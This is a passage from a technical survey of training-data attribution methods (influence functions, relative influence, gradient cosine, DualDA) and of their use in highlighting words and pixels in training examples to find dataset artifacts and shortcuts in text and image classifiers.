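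On AwA2, a set of animal photographs, most of the compared methods found the changed labels reasonably well. Koh and Liang's iterative solver was too slow for this test, because computing self-influence for every training image with it would have taken about a year.

### Relative influence

Barshan and colleagues remove the advantage of badly fitted examples by limiting how far the parameters may move. They ask which training example, when reweighted, would change the test loss most if the parameters could move by at most a distance $\delta$. Giving example $i$ extra weight $\epsilon$ moves the parameters by $-\epsilon H^{-1}g_i$, so the largest weight allowed is $\delta / \|H^{-1}g_i\|$. The best example is the one with the largest absolute value of

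$$\frac{I(z_i, z_{\text{test}})}{\|H^{-1}g_i\|}.$$

Relative influence, or RelatIF, divides a training example's influence by how far the example moves the parameters. An outlier that moves them a long way therefore ranks highly only if it moves them in a direction that matters for the test input. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, relative influence returned 26,430 different training images on average instead of 4,869, and the average probability of their labels rose from 0.511 to 0.928.

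A second version limits the expected squared change in the model's losses instead of the distance the parameters move. Its denominator is $\sqrt{I(z_i, z_i)}$, the square root of the example's self-influence. This version suits models where parameters of the same size can have very different effects on the output.

Either denominator changes what can be concluded from the ranking. Barshan and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the MNIST handwritten digits. For each of 100 test images, they removed the top-ranked training example and retrained the model. The parameters and training losses changed about ten times less when the examples were ranked by relative influence. These examples are more typical and more specific to the test input, but the model as a whole depends on them less. A high relative influence therefore doesn't mean that removing the example would change the prediction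 much.

### From relative influence to gradient cosine

Relative influence needs $H^{-1}g_i$ for every training example, whereas plain influence needs only one solution per test input. Heavy damping removes the problem. If $\lambda$ is much larger than every curvature in $H$, then $(H + \lambda I)^{-1} \approx I/\lambda$, with $I$ here the identity matrix, and

$$\frac{g_{\text{test}}^\top (H+\lambda I)^{-1} g_i}{\|(H+\lambda I)^{-1}g_i\|} \;\approx\; \frac{g_{\text{test}}\cdot g_i/\lambda}{\|g_i\|/\lambda} \;=\; \|g_{\text{test}}\|\,\cos(g_{\text{test}}, g_i).$$

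The damping cancels, and the length of the test gradient is the same for every training example, so the examples are ranked by their gradient cosine. The second version of relative influence gives the same ranking.

For example, suppose a model has two parameters, with curvatures of 1 and 0.1, and the test gradient is $(1, 0)$. An outlier has the gradient $(3, 4)$, and a typical training example has the gradient $(0.4, 0.3)$.

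| Score | Outlier | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Plain influence, no damping | 3 | 0.4 |
| Relative influence, no damping | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Relative influence, $\lambda = 10$ | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.60 | 0.80 |

Only plain influence ranks the outlier first. With damping ten times the largest curvature, relative influence is already close to the cosine. At the much lighter damping that people normally use, the two measures can rank examples differently, because the cosine gives flat and steep directions equal weight.

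Bacha and George use the gradient cosine for their image heatmaps, partly because it needs no Hessian. They motivate it by taking a small step that lowers the training example's loss by a fixed amount and calculating the effect on the test loss. Strictly, this gives the dot product divided by $\|g_i\|^2$, which would favour examples with tiny gradients. To get the cosine, the step must have a fixed length instead.

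The choice of score also changes the heatmap. The dot product of two gradients is their lengths times the cosine, so its derivative with respect to the training input has two parts:

$$\nabla_x (g_{\text{test}}\cdot g_i) = (g_{\text{test}}\cdot g_i)\,\big(\nabla_x \log\|g_i\| + \nabla_x \log|\cos(g_{\text{test}}, g_i)|\big).$$

The first term in the brackets doesn't depend on the test input, so it contributes the same pattern to every heatmap of a given training example. It highlights the words or pixels that affect how hard the example is to fit. Differentiating the cosine leaves only the second term, which is specific to the prediction.

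### Searching for similar representations

A simpler method ranks training examples by how close their representations $f_i$ are to $f_{\text{test}}$, measured by Euclidean distance, dot product or cosine, without using gradients. The closest examples are not necessarily influential, and because similarity doesn't depend on labels, an example that pushed the model towards another class can rank first.

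In *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP*, Pezeshkpour, Wallace and colleagues (2021) compared this search with gradient methods on BERT classifiers for sentiment analysis and inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another). For 50 test inputs per task, they removed the 500 top-ranked training examples, retrained, and recorded how far the probability of the original prediction fell. They also examined inference errors caused by an artifact, in which the model predicts that one sentence follows from the other merely because they share many words. For these errors, a useful ranking should return training pairs with high word overlap.

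| Score | Fall in probability, sentiment | Fall in probability, inference | Word overlap of top example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.40 |
| Representations, Euclidean | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Representations, cosine | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| Representations, dot product | 0.51 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Influence function | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
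| Relative influence (second version) | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| Representer points | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.43 |

Simple retrieval did about as well as the gradient methods on sentiment. On inference, the two gradient scores without normalisation had the largest effect when 500 examples were removed. When only 50 were removed, the influence function's effect was 0.042, barely above the 0.039 for random choice, while the representation dot product's was 0.106.

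The results in the word-overlap column depend on normalisation. The gradient cosine, relative influence and the representation cosine all detected the artifact, as did Euclidean distance, while the unnormalised scores stayed close to random. Someone who used plain influence to choose examples, hoping a heatmap would reveal this artifact, would probably have started from the wrong ones.

The overlap is nearly identical for the two cosines because the experiment used two labels and only the last layer's gradients. With two classes, the error vectors always point in the same or opposite directions. Apart from a small effect of the bias term, the gradient cosine therefore equals the representation cosine when the training label matches the predicted label, and its negative otherwise. Ranking by the gradient cosine is then a nearest-neighbour search that puts examples with the predicted label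 first. On sentiment, which also had two labels, taking the label into account increased the drop in probability from 0.43 to 0.53.

The Hessian made little difference to the rankings. Influence functions ordered the training examples much as the gradient dot product did, and relative influence much as the gradient cosine did. Using BERT's top five layers instead of only the last one also changed little. Testing all the layers wasn't possible because the solver became less stable with each layer added. The five-layer computation took about 5 minutes per test sentence on a 2015 graphics card, compared with under 0.01 seconds for the last layer and under 0.0001 seconds for representation similarity.

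The representations have to come from the model being explained. When Pezeshkpour and colleagues searched with a separate sentence encoder that they had not trained on the task, the results had no more word overlap than randomly chosen examples.

### Replacing the last layer

Surrogate methods replace the last layer with a simpler one whose output divides exactly among the training examples. Representer points, the older of the two main methods, retrain the last layer with a penalty $\lambda\|W\|^2$ on its weights, where $\lambda$ is now the strength of the penalty. At the minimum, the gradient of the loss and the gradient of the penalty cancel, which gives

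$$W = -\frac{1}{2\lambda n}\sum_i \frac{\partial L_i}{\partial \phi_i}\, f_i^\top,$$

where $\phi_i$ is the layer's output for training example $i$. Multiplying by $f_{\text{test}}$ turns the output for a test input into a sum with one term per training example. The ridge regression example in the previous section works the same way. Its second training point has a residual of 0.4 and a dot product of 6 with the test point, so its term is 2.4, the whole prediction.

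Representer points share part of the outlier problem because their terms still depend on how badly the model fits each example. In the word-overlap test, they did about as poorly as plain influence.

DualDA, the ranking method in DualXDA, uses a support vector machine instead. This is a linear classifier that tries to separate the classes by a margin, and only training examples on or inside the margin affect its weights. DualDA scores a training example as

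$$\tau_c = \lambda_{ic}\, f_i \cdot f_{\text{test}},$$

where the coefficient $\lambda_{ic}$ comes from fitting the classifier. It lies between 0 and a constant $C$ for examples of class $c$ and is zero or negative for the rest. Yolcu and colleagues prove that this score equals an influence function for the support vector machine, except for training examples exactly on the margin.

The constant $C$ controls how many examples get a nonzero score. At $C = 0.1$, the top 0.1% of the AwA2 training images accounted for all of the attribution. This short list is easy to read, but it contains only borderline and badly fitted images, because examples well outside the margin score zero. When $C$ is tiny, every example lies inside the margin and gets the same coefficient for its own class, so DualDA becomes a dot-product search among training images of the predicted class.

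After a one-off preparation step, DualDA took between 0.2 and 4 milliseconds per test image on one graphics card. Koh and Liang's iterative solver took 35 minutes per image on AwA2 for the last layer alone, or almost seven weeks for 2,000 images. *Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA* reports a speed-up of up to 4,100,000 times over this solver and up to 11,000 times over the fastest approximation of influence functions. When preparation time is included, the speed-up over the fastest approximation falls to 175 times on MNIST, 383 on CIFAR-10 and 520 on AwA2. The difference matters for someone who wants to examine every error in a test set, though few users need a single explanation within milliseconds.

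An explanation based on a surrogate describes the surrogate, so the surrogate's outputs should be compared with the original model's. Yolcu and colleagues found close agreement overall on all three datasets. Both surrogates also treat the representations as fixed, so they can't account for how a training image helped the earlier layers learn to detect features such as an edge or a snout.

### The class tests

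Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, propose minimal tests for a ranking. The identical-class test requires the top-ranked training example to have the class that the model predicted, because an explanation such as "this is a cat because it resembles this dog" would make users doubt even a sound prediction. For the identical-subclass test, the experimenter merges dissimilar classes into one, trains a model on the merged labels, and checks whether the top-ranked example comes from the same original class as the test input. A third test checks whether a trained model and a randomly initialised one produce different rankings, as they should. Bacha and George chose the gradient cosine mainly because, they report, it satisfied the three tests best among the scores that Hanawa and colleagues evaluated.

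The class test measures whether an explanation makes sense to a reader, not whether the influence is real. In Koh and Liang's experiment, photographs of dogs helped a network recognise a fish. A ranking that returns those photographs fails the test even if retraining would confirm their effect.

Some methods also pass the class test almost automatically. Representations from a ReLU layer have no negative entries, so $f_i \cdot f_{\text{test}}$ can't be negative. A positive DualDA score then requires a positive coefficient, and only training examples of the predicted class can have one. The same holds for representer points with cross-entropy loss. DualDA's perfect score on the class test for AwA2 is therefore weak evidence of quality. The subclass test is harder, and no method scored above 0.8 on it.

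The gradient cosine was among the methods that scored below 0.2 on the class test on AwA2, which conflicts with the earlier finding about it. One possible reason is compression. Yolcu and colleagues used random projection to reduce each gradient from about 25 million entries to 128. This adds a random error of roughly $1/\sqrt{128} \approx 0.09$ to each cosine, enough to change the top five among tens of thousands of images. Compression can't be the whole explanation, because TracIn used the same compression and did better.

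The paper treats positive influence function scores as support for a prediction, but its printed formula has a minus sign, which would mean that examples with positive scores count against the prediction. If the code has the same sign, the class test examined the wrong end of the ranking. Checking both ends would guard against this error.

DualDA did best when a shortcut caused the prediction. Yolcu and colleagues added a small box or a frame to some training images of one class, then looked for those images among the top-ranked examples when the same mark caused a misclassification. On AwA2, DualDA found them perfectly, representer points scored 0.2, and every other method failed almost completely. But the result depends heavily on $C$, and nobody knows in advance which setting will reveal an unknown shortcut. On MNIST, DualDA failed at the three main settings and succeeded only at $C =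 10^{-9}$, where it should be close to a simple similarity search within the class.

### Predicting the effect of retraining

The most common recent measure of how well scores predict the results of retraining is the linear datamodeling score. Researchers train many models on random subsets of the training data. For each subset, they add up the scores of its examples. They then compute the rank correlation between these totals and the outputs of the retrained models. A score of 1 means the totals put the outputs in exactly the right order. On AwA2, DualDA came third of nine methods, although it wasn't designed to predict the results of retraining. Because the measure uses sums over large random subsets, a good result doesn't guarantee that the first three examples in a ranking are the right ones.

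Evidence for language models is thinner. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) introduced the *DATE-LM* benchmark because they saw critical gaps in the systematic evaluation of attribution for these models. Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026) propose STRIDE, which learns small adjustments that imitate the effect of training on a subset, and report state-of-the-art results for attributing predictions to pre-training data. A third-party results site lists STRIDE's linear datamodeling score as about 0.18 on one benchmark. If that figure is right, even a leading method predicts the order of retrained language models' outputs only slightly better than chance.

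The best score therefore depends on what the explanation is for:

| Purpose | Suitable score | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Finding mislabelled or unusual training examples | Self-influence | Slow without an approximation; the gradient cosine can't replace it, because every example scores 1 with itself |
| Estimating the effect of removing examples | Plain influence | Often inaccurate for neural networks, so important cases need retraining |
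| Choosing examples for a heatmap that explains one prediction | Gradient cosine, or relative influence if the extra computation is affordable | A high score doesn't mean that the example had a large effect |
| Searching a very large training set quickly | Cosine of the model's own representations, limited to the predicted class | Shows resemblance, with no estimate of influence |
| Dividing an output among the training examples | Representer points or DualDA | Explains a replacement for the last layer |
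| Explaining thousands of predictions | DualDA | Results depend on $C$ |

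## Highlighting words in training text to find dataset artifacts

After training examples are ranked, someone still has to work out what they have in common. Pezeshkpour and colleagues devised training-feature attribution for this purpose. In their paper, released in 2021 and published in 2022, they use it to look for artifacts in the training data of text classifiers, including some that nobody had reported before.

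### Artifacts in the data and in the model

Calling a correlation an artifact requires knowing that it doesn't hold in the task itself, but nobody can sample from the ideal task directly. Pezeshkpour and colleagues suggest instead imagining well-trained experts who label texts from the setting where people will use the model.

A dataset can contain an artifact that the model ignores, and a model can use an artifact for some predictions but not others. Word statistics only show whether the correlation exists. Pointwise mutual information (PMI), for example, compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would if they were independent:

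$$\text{PMI}(w, y) = \log\frac{P(w, y)}{P(w)\,P(y)}.$$

This calculation doesn't use a model, so it can't show whether a particular model relies on the word. Attribution methods can address that question because they start from the model's predictions.

Pezeshkpour and colleagues call an artifact granular if it is a single token, such as the exclamation mark in toxic tweets, and abstract if it is a pattern, such as word overlap between the two sentences in natural language inference data. The shared words differ from pair to pair, so a list of frequent words won't reveal the overlap. A reader has to notice that the highlighted words appear in both sentences.

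### Heatmaps, token counts and a word classifier

**Heatmaps.** The first output displays the training examples at the top and bottom of the ranking and colours each token by its effect on the influence score. Pezeshkpour and colleagues compute a token's score by averaging the entries of the gradient with respect to its embedding:

$$s_t = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{\partial I(z, z_{\text{test}})}{\partial e_j(t)},$$

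where $m$ is the number of entries in the embedding. The average keeps its sign, so the heatmap can distinguish tokens that raise the influence score from tokens that lower it.

However, positive and negative derivatives can cancel in the average. If an embedding has two entries with derivatives of 3 and −3, the token's score is zero even though the influence score is very sensitive to the embedding. The average describes what happens when every entry of the embedding rises by the same amount, which doesn't correspond to replacing the word with another one. Masking the word and recomputing the influence score would give a number easier to interpret. Pezeshkpour and colleagues also tried Integrated Gradients on the training examples, but used the averaged gradient for their two discoveries.

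The second output is a list of token counts. The method takes the top and bottom $k$ percent of the ranking for a test input, keeps the highest-scoring token from each training example, and sorts these tokens by how often they occur. With 5,000 training examples and $k = 10$, this reduces 1,000 texts to a short list of words. Common tokens tend to rank higher because they appear in more examples and so have more chances to score highest. The same count on randomly chosen training examples is therefore needed as a baseline, to find words that are more frequent in the influential ones.

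**A word classifier.** The third output comes from a logistic regression that predicts whether a training example belongs to the top or the bottom of the ranking:

$$P(\text{top} \mid x) = \sigma\Big(\beta_0 + \sum_w \beta_w\, c_w(x)\Big).$$

Here $c_w(x)$ is the number of times word $w$ occurs in the text $x$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The word counts are called a bag-of-words representation because they ignore word order. The user sees the words with the largest weights $\beta_w$.

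This output does not use saliency. The method never differentiates the influence score with respect to the text, and it does not use the original model after producing the ranking. A large weight shows that a word tends to occur in influential examples, but not that the word makes them influential. If "white" and "trash" always appeared together, the word classifier's weights would not show which word made the examples influential.

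The lowest-ranked examples also affect what the word classifier learns. If examples are ranked by Euclidean distance between representations, the lowest are the texts least similar to the test input. If they are ranked by a signed score such as relative influence, the lowest are those that count most against the prediction. These can closely resemble the test input and differ only in their label. A word that is common in both the highest- and lowest-ranked examples then gets little weight, even if it strongly affects the model's prediction.

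### The four steps

Pezeshkpour and colleagues combine these outputs in a procedure for finding artifacts:

1. Build a validation set, either from an ordinary split of the data or from a small number of deliberately difficult examples.
2. For each validation example, compute a saliency map, rank the training examples, and score the tokens in the influential ones.
3. For single-token artifacts, add up the token rankings over the whole validation set and look for words that appear unusually often. For patterns, read the heatmaps.
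4. Verify each candidate by editing validation examples and observing whether the model's predictions change.

They rank the training examples by relative influence or by Euclidean distance. *Introducing Gradient-Based Methods and Diagnostic Benchmarks to Trace Errors* (Pezeshkpour, 2022) reports a test that helps explain why they don't use plain influence. The test used training sentences as inputs and checked whether each method ranked the identical sentence first. On sentiment data, Euclidean distance always did and relative influence did 95.8% of the time. Plain influence almost never did, because it ranked the same few outliers highest for every input.

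The third step adds up rankings instead of raw scores, so nobody has to choose a threshold above which a token counts as important. A person still has to decide which frequent words are suspicious and what the heatmaps have in common.

### The validation set has to show the artifact

The method examines only the training examples that influence predictions on the validation set. If none of those predictions depends on an artifact, the method will miss it, however strong the artifact is in the training data.

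Another weakness of a random validation split is that it usually contains the same artifacts as the training set. Suppose nearly every tweet with an exclamation mark is toxic in both sets. The classifier will label these tweets correctly, so a search that starts from its mistakes will miss the artifact. To reveal it, the validation set needs harmless tweets with exclamation marks, but someone would have to suspect the exclamation mark already to collect them on purpose.

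Pezeshkpour and colleagues say the biggest caveat to their approach is that it needs a good validation set, and they suggest that annotators could build such sets interactively. They tested whether the method could recover two known artifacts, ratings written in film reviews and word overlap in natural language inference, using test sets they chose so that every example showed the artifact.

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, also stress the choice of validation set. They studied reward models, which learn from people's choices between two responses and provide the training signal for a language model. They changed 6.56% of the labels in a training set of 15,000 comparisons to favour the longer response. To find the changed labels, they measured each comparison's influence on a validation set of 2,629 comparisons in which the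 preferred response was both helpful and short. They used a second validation set, of only 171 comparisons, to find labels they had changed to favour flattery. In both experiments, influence functions outperformed every baseline, including asking GPT-4o to find the biased labels. On the original data, human annotators judged 47 of 100 flagged comparisons to be mislabelled.

These results show that a small, targeted validation set can be enough to find examples of a known bias. But Min and colleagues chose the bias first and built the set around it, so the experiments don't show that the method would find a bias nobody suspected. The researchers also scored whole comparisons, so the reader still has to find the relevant words in each one.

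### Punctuation and common words in hate-speech data

Earlier research found that hate-speech detectors tend to give higher toxicity scores to tweets in African American Vernacular English. Pezeshkpour and colleagues looked for the source of such errors in DWMW17, a dataset of about 25,000 tweets labeled hate speech, offensive or non-toxic. They fine-tuned BERT on 5,000 of these tweets and set aside 2,000 for validation and 2,000 for testing. The classifier's accuracy was 91.1%.

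The researchers first read influential training tweets without highlights. The tweets that influenced errors looked different from those that influenced correct predictions, but the researchers couldn't identify a problem in them. They then counted the highest-scoring tokens across all misclassified tweets, leaving out words from a hate-speech lexicon because those words do indicate toxicity.

Training-feature attribution produced the tokens "@", "white", "trash", "!", "you" and "is". Saliency on the test tweets produced ".", "you", "@", "the", ":" and "&". To check both lists, the researchers masked each token in tweets that contained it and recorded how often the prediction changed.

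| Masked token | Method that found it | Predictions that changed |
|---|---|---|
| white | Training-feature attribution | 33.3% |
| you | Both | 13.6% |
| the | Saliency | 12.7% |
| is | Training-feature attribution | 12.5% |
| . | Saliency | 12.1% |
| : | Saliency | 11.1% |
| @ | Both | 10.5% |
| ! | Training-feature attribution | 7.6% |
| & | Saliency | 7.1% |
| trash | Training-feature attribution | 5.0% |
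| Random token | Neither | 1.8% |

The classifier clearly depends on these tokens, since masking any of them changed far more predictions than masking a random token. But this test gives little reason to prefer training-feature attribution to saliency. Masking one of the six tokens that training-feature attribution found changed 13.8% of predictions on average, compared with 11.2% for the six that saliency found. Without "white", the average for training-feature attribution falls to 9.8%.

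The result for "white" is also hard to interpret. "White trash" is an insult, so masking either word can change the meaning of a tweet, and a different prediction may then be correct. "@" and "you" often address another person, and abusive tweets may do this more often than harmless ones. Whether such a correlation is an artifact depends on the task, and masking can't determine this. "Is", "the" and the full stop are clearer examples of artifacts because they have no obvious connection with toxicity. PMI and a related word statistic also ranked these three tokens and "trash" highly, which is evidence of a correlation in the training data.

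The study doesn't explain the dialect bias that prompted it. None of the tokens is specific to African American Vernacular English, and neither list includes "yo" from the hypothetical tweet in the paper's introduction.

Masking a token in a test tweet shows that the classifier relies on it, but not that the influential training tweets caused this reliance. Testing whether they did would require removing the token from those training tweets, retraining, and checking whether masking it in test tweets still changed the predictions. Pezeshkpour and colleagues did not run this test, so their experiment supports the saliency half of the explanation better than the influence half.

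### Question form in BoolQ

The second discovery is a pattern in BoolQ, a reading comprehension dataset. Each example has a question and a Wikipedia passage, and the model has to answer yes or no. Pezeshkpour and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on 8,000 examples and tested it on about 3,000, of which it answered 77.5% correctly.

The researchers looked at the questions the model got wrong and read the most influential training examples for each. These often had the same form as the test question. For "Is veterinary science the same as veterinary medicine?", the top training example asked whether Thai basil is the same as sweet basil. The subjects are unrelated, but both questions have the form "Is X the same as Y?".

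To check this impression, they trained a word classifier for each test question containing "same" to separate its 10 most influential training examples from its 10 least influential. For half of these questions, "same" was among the 10 words with the largest weights. This is weak confirmation, because 20 examples with full passages contain far more than 20 distinct words. Many different sets of weights can therefore separate the two groups. On the other hand, training questions with the same form but the opposite answer may have been among the least influential examples, which would have reduced the weight of "same".

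The researchers then reworded every test question of this form in two ways. "Is X and Y the same?" keeps the meaning, so no answer should change, but 10% did. "Is X different from Y?" reverses the meaning, so every answer should change, but only 23% did. In the other 77% of cases, the model gave the same answer to a question and its opposite, so one of the two answers must be wrong.

The model evidently doesn't follow the meaning of these questions, but this doesn't show that it relies on their form. If it depended heavily on the phrase "the same as", removing the phrase should have changed more answers. It may instead have ignored most of the question and answered from the passage. Pairing each passage with an unrelated question would help distinguish these explanations, because a model that relies only on the passage would keep its answer. Pezeshkpour and colleagues conclude only that the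 model might use the form of the question in a way that doesn't match its meaning. They also acknowledge that this form isn't associated with a particular answer in the dataset, so it doesn't quite meet their definition of an artifact.

Another reason for caution is that both discoveries come from fine-tuned BERT classifiers, and influence was computed from last-layer gradients only. With two labels, ranking training examples this way is close to searching for similar representations. If BERT gives similarly worded questions similar representations, the search will return them whether or not the wording caused the error.

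Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, found that gradient similarity depended strongly on form in much larger models. They rewrote the questions from five benchmarks in seven answer formats, including true/false, multiple choice and JSON, and compared gradients in eight language models. After correction for noise, the average cosine was about 0.4 between different benchmarks with the same kind of answer format and about zero within the same benchmark when the kind of format differed.

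All BoolQ questions share one answer format, so this finding doesn't apply to them directly. But it suggests checking, as a control, whether influential examples match the form of the test question as often when the model answers correctly as when it answers incorrectly. If they do, the shared form reflects how the ranking works and doesn't explain the mistakes.

### Text applications from 2025 and 2026

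Researchers have since applied related methods to generative language models, where common words cause similar trouble. Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *IF-GUIDE*, searched for training text that makes a language model produce toxic output. They found that documents with high influence scores often contained many harmless tokens, such as punctuation and "the". Their solution is to compare influence on a set of toxic texts $T$ with influence on a set of non-toxic texts $S$:

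$$\Delta I(z) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{q \in T} I(z, q) \;-\; \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{q \in S} I(z, q).$$

A token that helps the model predict text of any kind contributes to both averages, so most of its effect cancels out. The hate-speech study could have made a similar comparison by subtracting the token counts for correctly classified tweets from those for misclassified ones. That would have shown whether "is" was related to the errors or merely common.

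*Concept Influence* describes a related problem in which standard influence functions pointed to groups of training texts about legal frameworks or tax because such terms happened to appear in the prompt. To give the reader broader themes to check instead of lists of words, the researchers grouped training data with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activations into features that people can often interpret.

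Highlighted words can also suggest a pattern without grouping. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) scores each token in a training text by how much its log-likelihood differs between two updated versions of the model. In an example about style, the highlighted tokens were first-person narration, a pattern that no single word would have revealed.

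*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) searches for artifacts without influence functions or saliency. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text. The method keeps the patterns that statistical tests on two separate parts of the data associate with a label. A language model then edits texts to remove each pattern while preserving the correct label, and the researchers measure how far the classifier's probability for the associated label falls. In an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 preserved the correct label. Editing texts this way is a better check than masking "white", which can change the correct answer.

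The procedure selected ten patterns in MNLI, a large inference dataset, including word overlap and negation. The edits confirmed that BERT relied on nine of them, but that RoBERTa, a similar model, relied on only six. Neither model relied on the pattern of a premise with "always" or "every" followed by a hypothesis with "never" or "no", even though the odds of its associated label were about ten times higher when it was present.

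Testing combinations of words also helped on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments with toxicity labels. The ten words with the highest PMI were all insults. UNMASK found patterns that covered six of the eight demographic groups annotated in the dataset, though it had no access to those annotations.

UNMASK avoids the main obstacle to training-feature attribution because it doesn't need a validation set that exposes the artifact. But it can find only patterns that code can detect in the text, so it misses artifacts of topic or style. It may also overestimate the effect of any one pattern, because its edits often remove several at once. UNMASK finds patterns in the dataset as a whole and doesn't estimate which training examples affected a particular prediction.

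## Highlighting pixels in training and test images

When Bacha and George applied training-feature attribution to photographs in October 2025, they had to smooth the scores to make them readable, because a highlighted pixel, unlike a highlighted word, means almost nothing without its neighbours.

### Averaging over noisy copies

The method ranks training images by gradient cosine and then differentiates the cosine with respect to the training image:

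$$s(x) = \nabla_x \cos\big(g_{\text{test}},\, g(x)\big),$$

where $g(x)$ is the loss gradient for training image $x$ and its label. Each entry shows how a small change to one colour value of one pixel would change the cosine. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of these values, and neighbouring ones often have very different derivatives. In networks with ReLU activations, a tiny change to the image can switch a unit on or off, which makes the gradient jump.

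This problem is less severe for text. A sentence has perhaps 20 tokens, and each token's score combines hundreds of derivatives, one for each entry of its embedding. A reader can also still understand the other words when one has a strange score.

Bacha and George therefore apply SmoothGrad, which averages the map over noisy copies of the training image. Averaging the gradients gives the gradient of the average cosine, so the smoothed map shows which pixels affect the average cosine across the copies, not only the cosine of the original. The test gradient stays the same, but each copy needs its own training gradient and a second backward pass. Ten heatmaps with 50 copies each take 500 of these double passes.

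The paper compares maps made from 1 to 100 noisy copies of the photograph, with noise from 0% to 50% of the pixel range. It recommends about 50 copies and noise of 5% to 20%, in line with the advice of Smilkov and colleagues. Too little noise leaves the map speckled. With too much, the copies no longer resemble the photograph, so the map shows how the network responds to noise. The paper bases its choice mostly on how the maps look, and it acknowledges that the speckle might reflect something the network really learned.

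The smoothed map is also still a gradient, so it measures sensitivity rather than contribution and can give a feature the wrong sign, as the gradient did in the ridge regression example.

Most of the demonstrations use ResNet-18, a convolutional network that Bacha and George fine-tuned on Pascal VOC 2012, a set of photographs with 20 kinds of object. The objects are often off-centre, so a map that always highlighted the middle of the picture would miss many of them. In the published examples, the maps highlight the object in the training image that also appears in the test image. A numerical test that briefly trains the network on only the highlighted pixels also gives the maps some support.

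### Layers and architectures

A map can also be computed for an inner layer of the network. Bacha and George take the loss gradients with respect to that layer's activations for both images, compute the cosine between them, and differentiate it with respect to the training image's activations. Because this cosine uses activation gradients instead of parameter gradients, it is a different score, and the resulting map is not just a coarser version of the pixel map.

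In the third block of ResNet-18, the activations form a 14 by 14 grid, and each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels of the photograph. Deeper layers have fewer cells, and their maps look smoother because they have to be enlarged more. The same object stays highlighted until the last block, where the highlight spreads over much more of the image. A smooth map from a deep layer is therefore not necessarily more accurate.

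Vision transformers produce maps with a visible grid. The version tested here, ViT-B/16, cuts the image into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and turns each into one token. The gradient reaches a square's pixels only through its token, and scores within a square often look almost uniform. The edges of a highlighted area then follow the grid instead of the object, so it makes sense to report one score per square. The deeper ResNet-50 gave slightly less noisy maps than ResNet-18.

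### One training image, several heatmaps

Bacha and George also trained a network to recognise several objects in the same photograph. They took one training image with a person and a dog and computed its heatmap for two test images. The heatmap highlighted the person for the test image labelled "person" and the dog for the one labelled "dog". A second example, with a cat and a person, gave a similar result.

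This shows that the heatmap depends on the prediction being explained, but the test images differed in both label and content. An ordinary saliency map of the training image, computed once for the "person" score and once for the "dog" score, might have highlighted the same two regions. Two test images with the same label, such as a dog's face and a dog seen from behind, would better test whether the heatmap depends on the test image's content.

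### A sheep mistaken for a dog

In another example, the network classified a sheep as a dog. Bacha and George computed the test gradient with the correct label, "sheep", and looked at the most harmful training images, those with the lowest cosines.

The two most harmful images were a dalmatian that looked rather like the sheep and a photograph of a dog and a sheep together. The heatmap is more useful for the second image, where it highlights the dog. Without it, a reader couldn't tell which animal had caused the harm. This plausibly explains one error, but nobody removed the dog and retrained the network to confirm it.

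The ranking also depends on the label used. With 20 classes, the training images that count most against "sheep" are not always the ones that most support "dog". Someone explaining why a sheep was classified as a dog should also run the ranking with the predicted label, and be more confident if the same images come out on top in both.

### A red patch missing from the test image

Next, Bacha and George created their own artifact by adding a red square to the bottom right corner of training photographs of sheep. They then fine-tuned ResNet-18 to distinguish sheep from cows. The test photographs had no square. The network learned to use the square as a sign of a sheep, and it often classified sheep without one as cows.

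They explained one of these errors with Grad-CAM, a saliency method that highlights image regions by weighting the activations of a late convolutional layer. Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep. No saliency map of this test image could have highlighted the square, because the image doesn't contain it. The most influential training images were sheep with the square, and the training heatmap highlighted the square.

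As explained earlier, a ranking by last-layer gradients in a two-class problem puts images with the test gradient's label first. When the test gradient is computed with the correct label, the sheep with red squares are therefore at the helpful end. Anyone who looked only at harmful images, as in the previous example, would find cows and miss the square.

The same simplification suggests a different reading, that the heatmap highlights the square because the square makes the training image *less* influential on the test sheep. Suppose the last layer has one feature for sheep and one for the square. The test image has the values $(1, 0)$, and a training image with the square has $(1, 1)$. Their cosine is 0.71, but without the square it would be 1. The derivative of the cosine is $+0.35$ for the sheep feature and $-0.35$ for the square feature, so the heatmap would highlight the square.

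Bacha and George interpret the heatmap as evidence that the patch largely drives the model's predictions. The calculation suggests instead that the patch made the training image less useful for learning about sheep without patches. Both interpretations fit the experiment, and a heatmap of absolute values can't distinguish between them. The signs may also differ between gradients from the whole network and gradients from the last layer, which is another reason to show them in the heatmap.

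### A patch present in the test image

A larger experiment uses the dog, ship and automobile classes from CIFAR-10. Bacha and George added a coloured square to a fixed share of the training images of dogs and trained a small network from scratch, repeating this for 17 shares between 0% and 100%. They also added the square to test images of ships to see whether the network would classify them as dogs.

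As more of the dogs in the training images had the square, accuracy on ships with the square fell quickly. No ship in the training images had the square. Accuracy on dogs without the square fell too, but the network still recognised them until almost every dog in the training images had the square.

For each share, Bacha and George took five ships with the square and found the ten most harmful training images for each ship. They then measured what proportion of the top 10% of pixels in each heatmap lay inside the square. This proportion rose as the square became more common in the training set.

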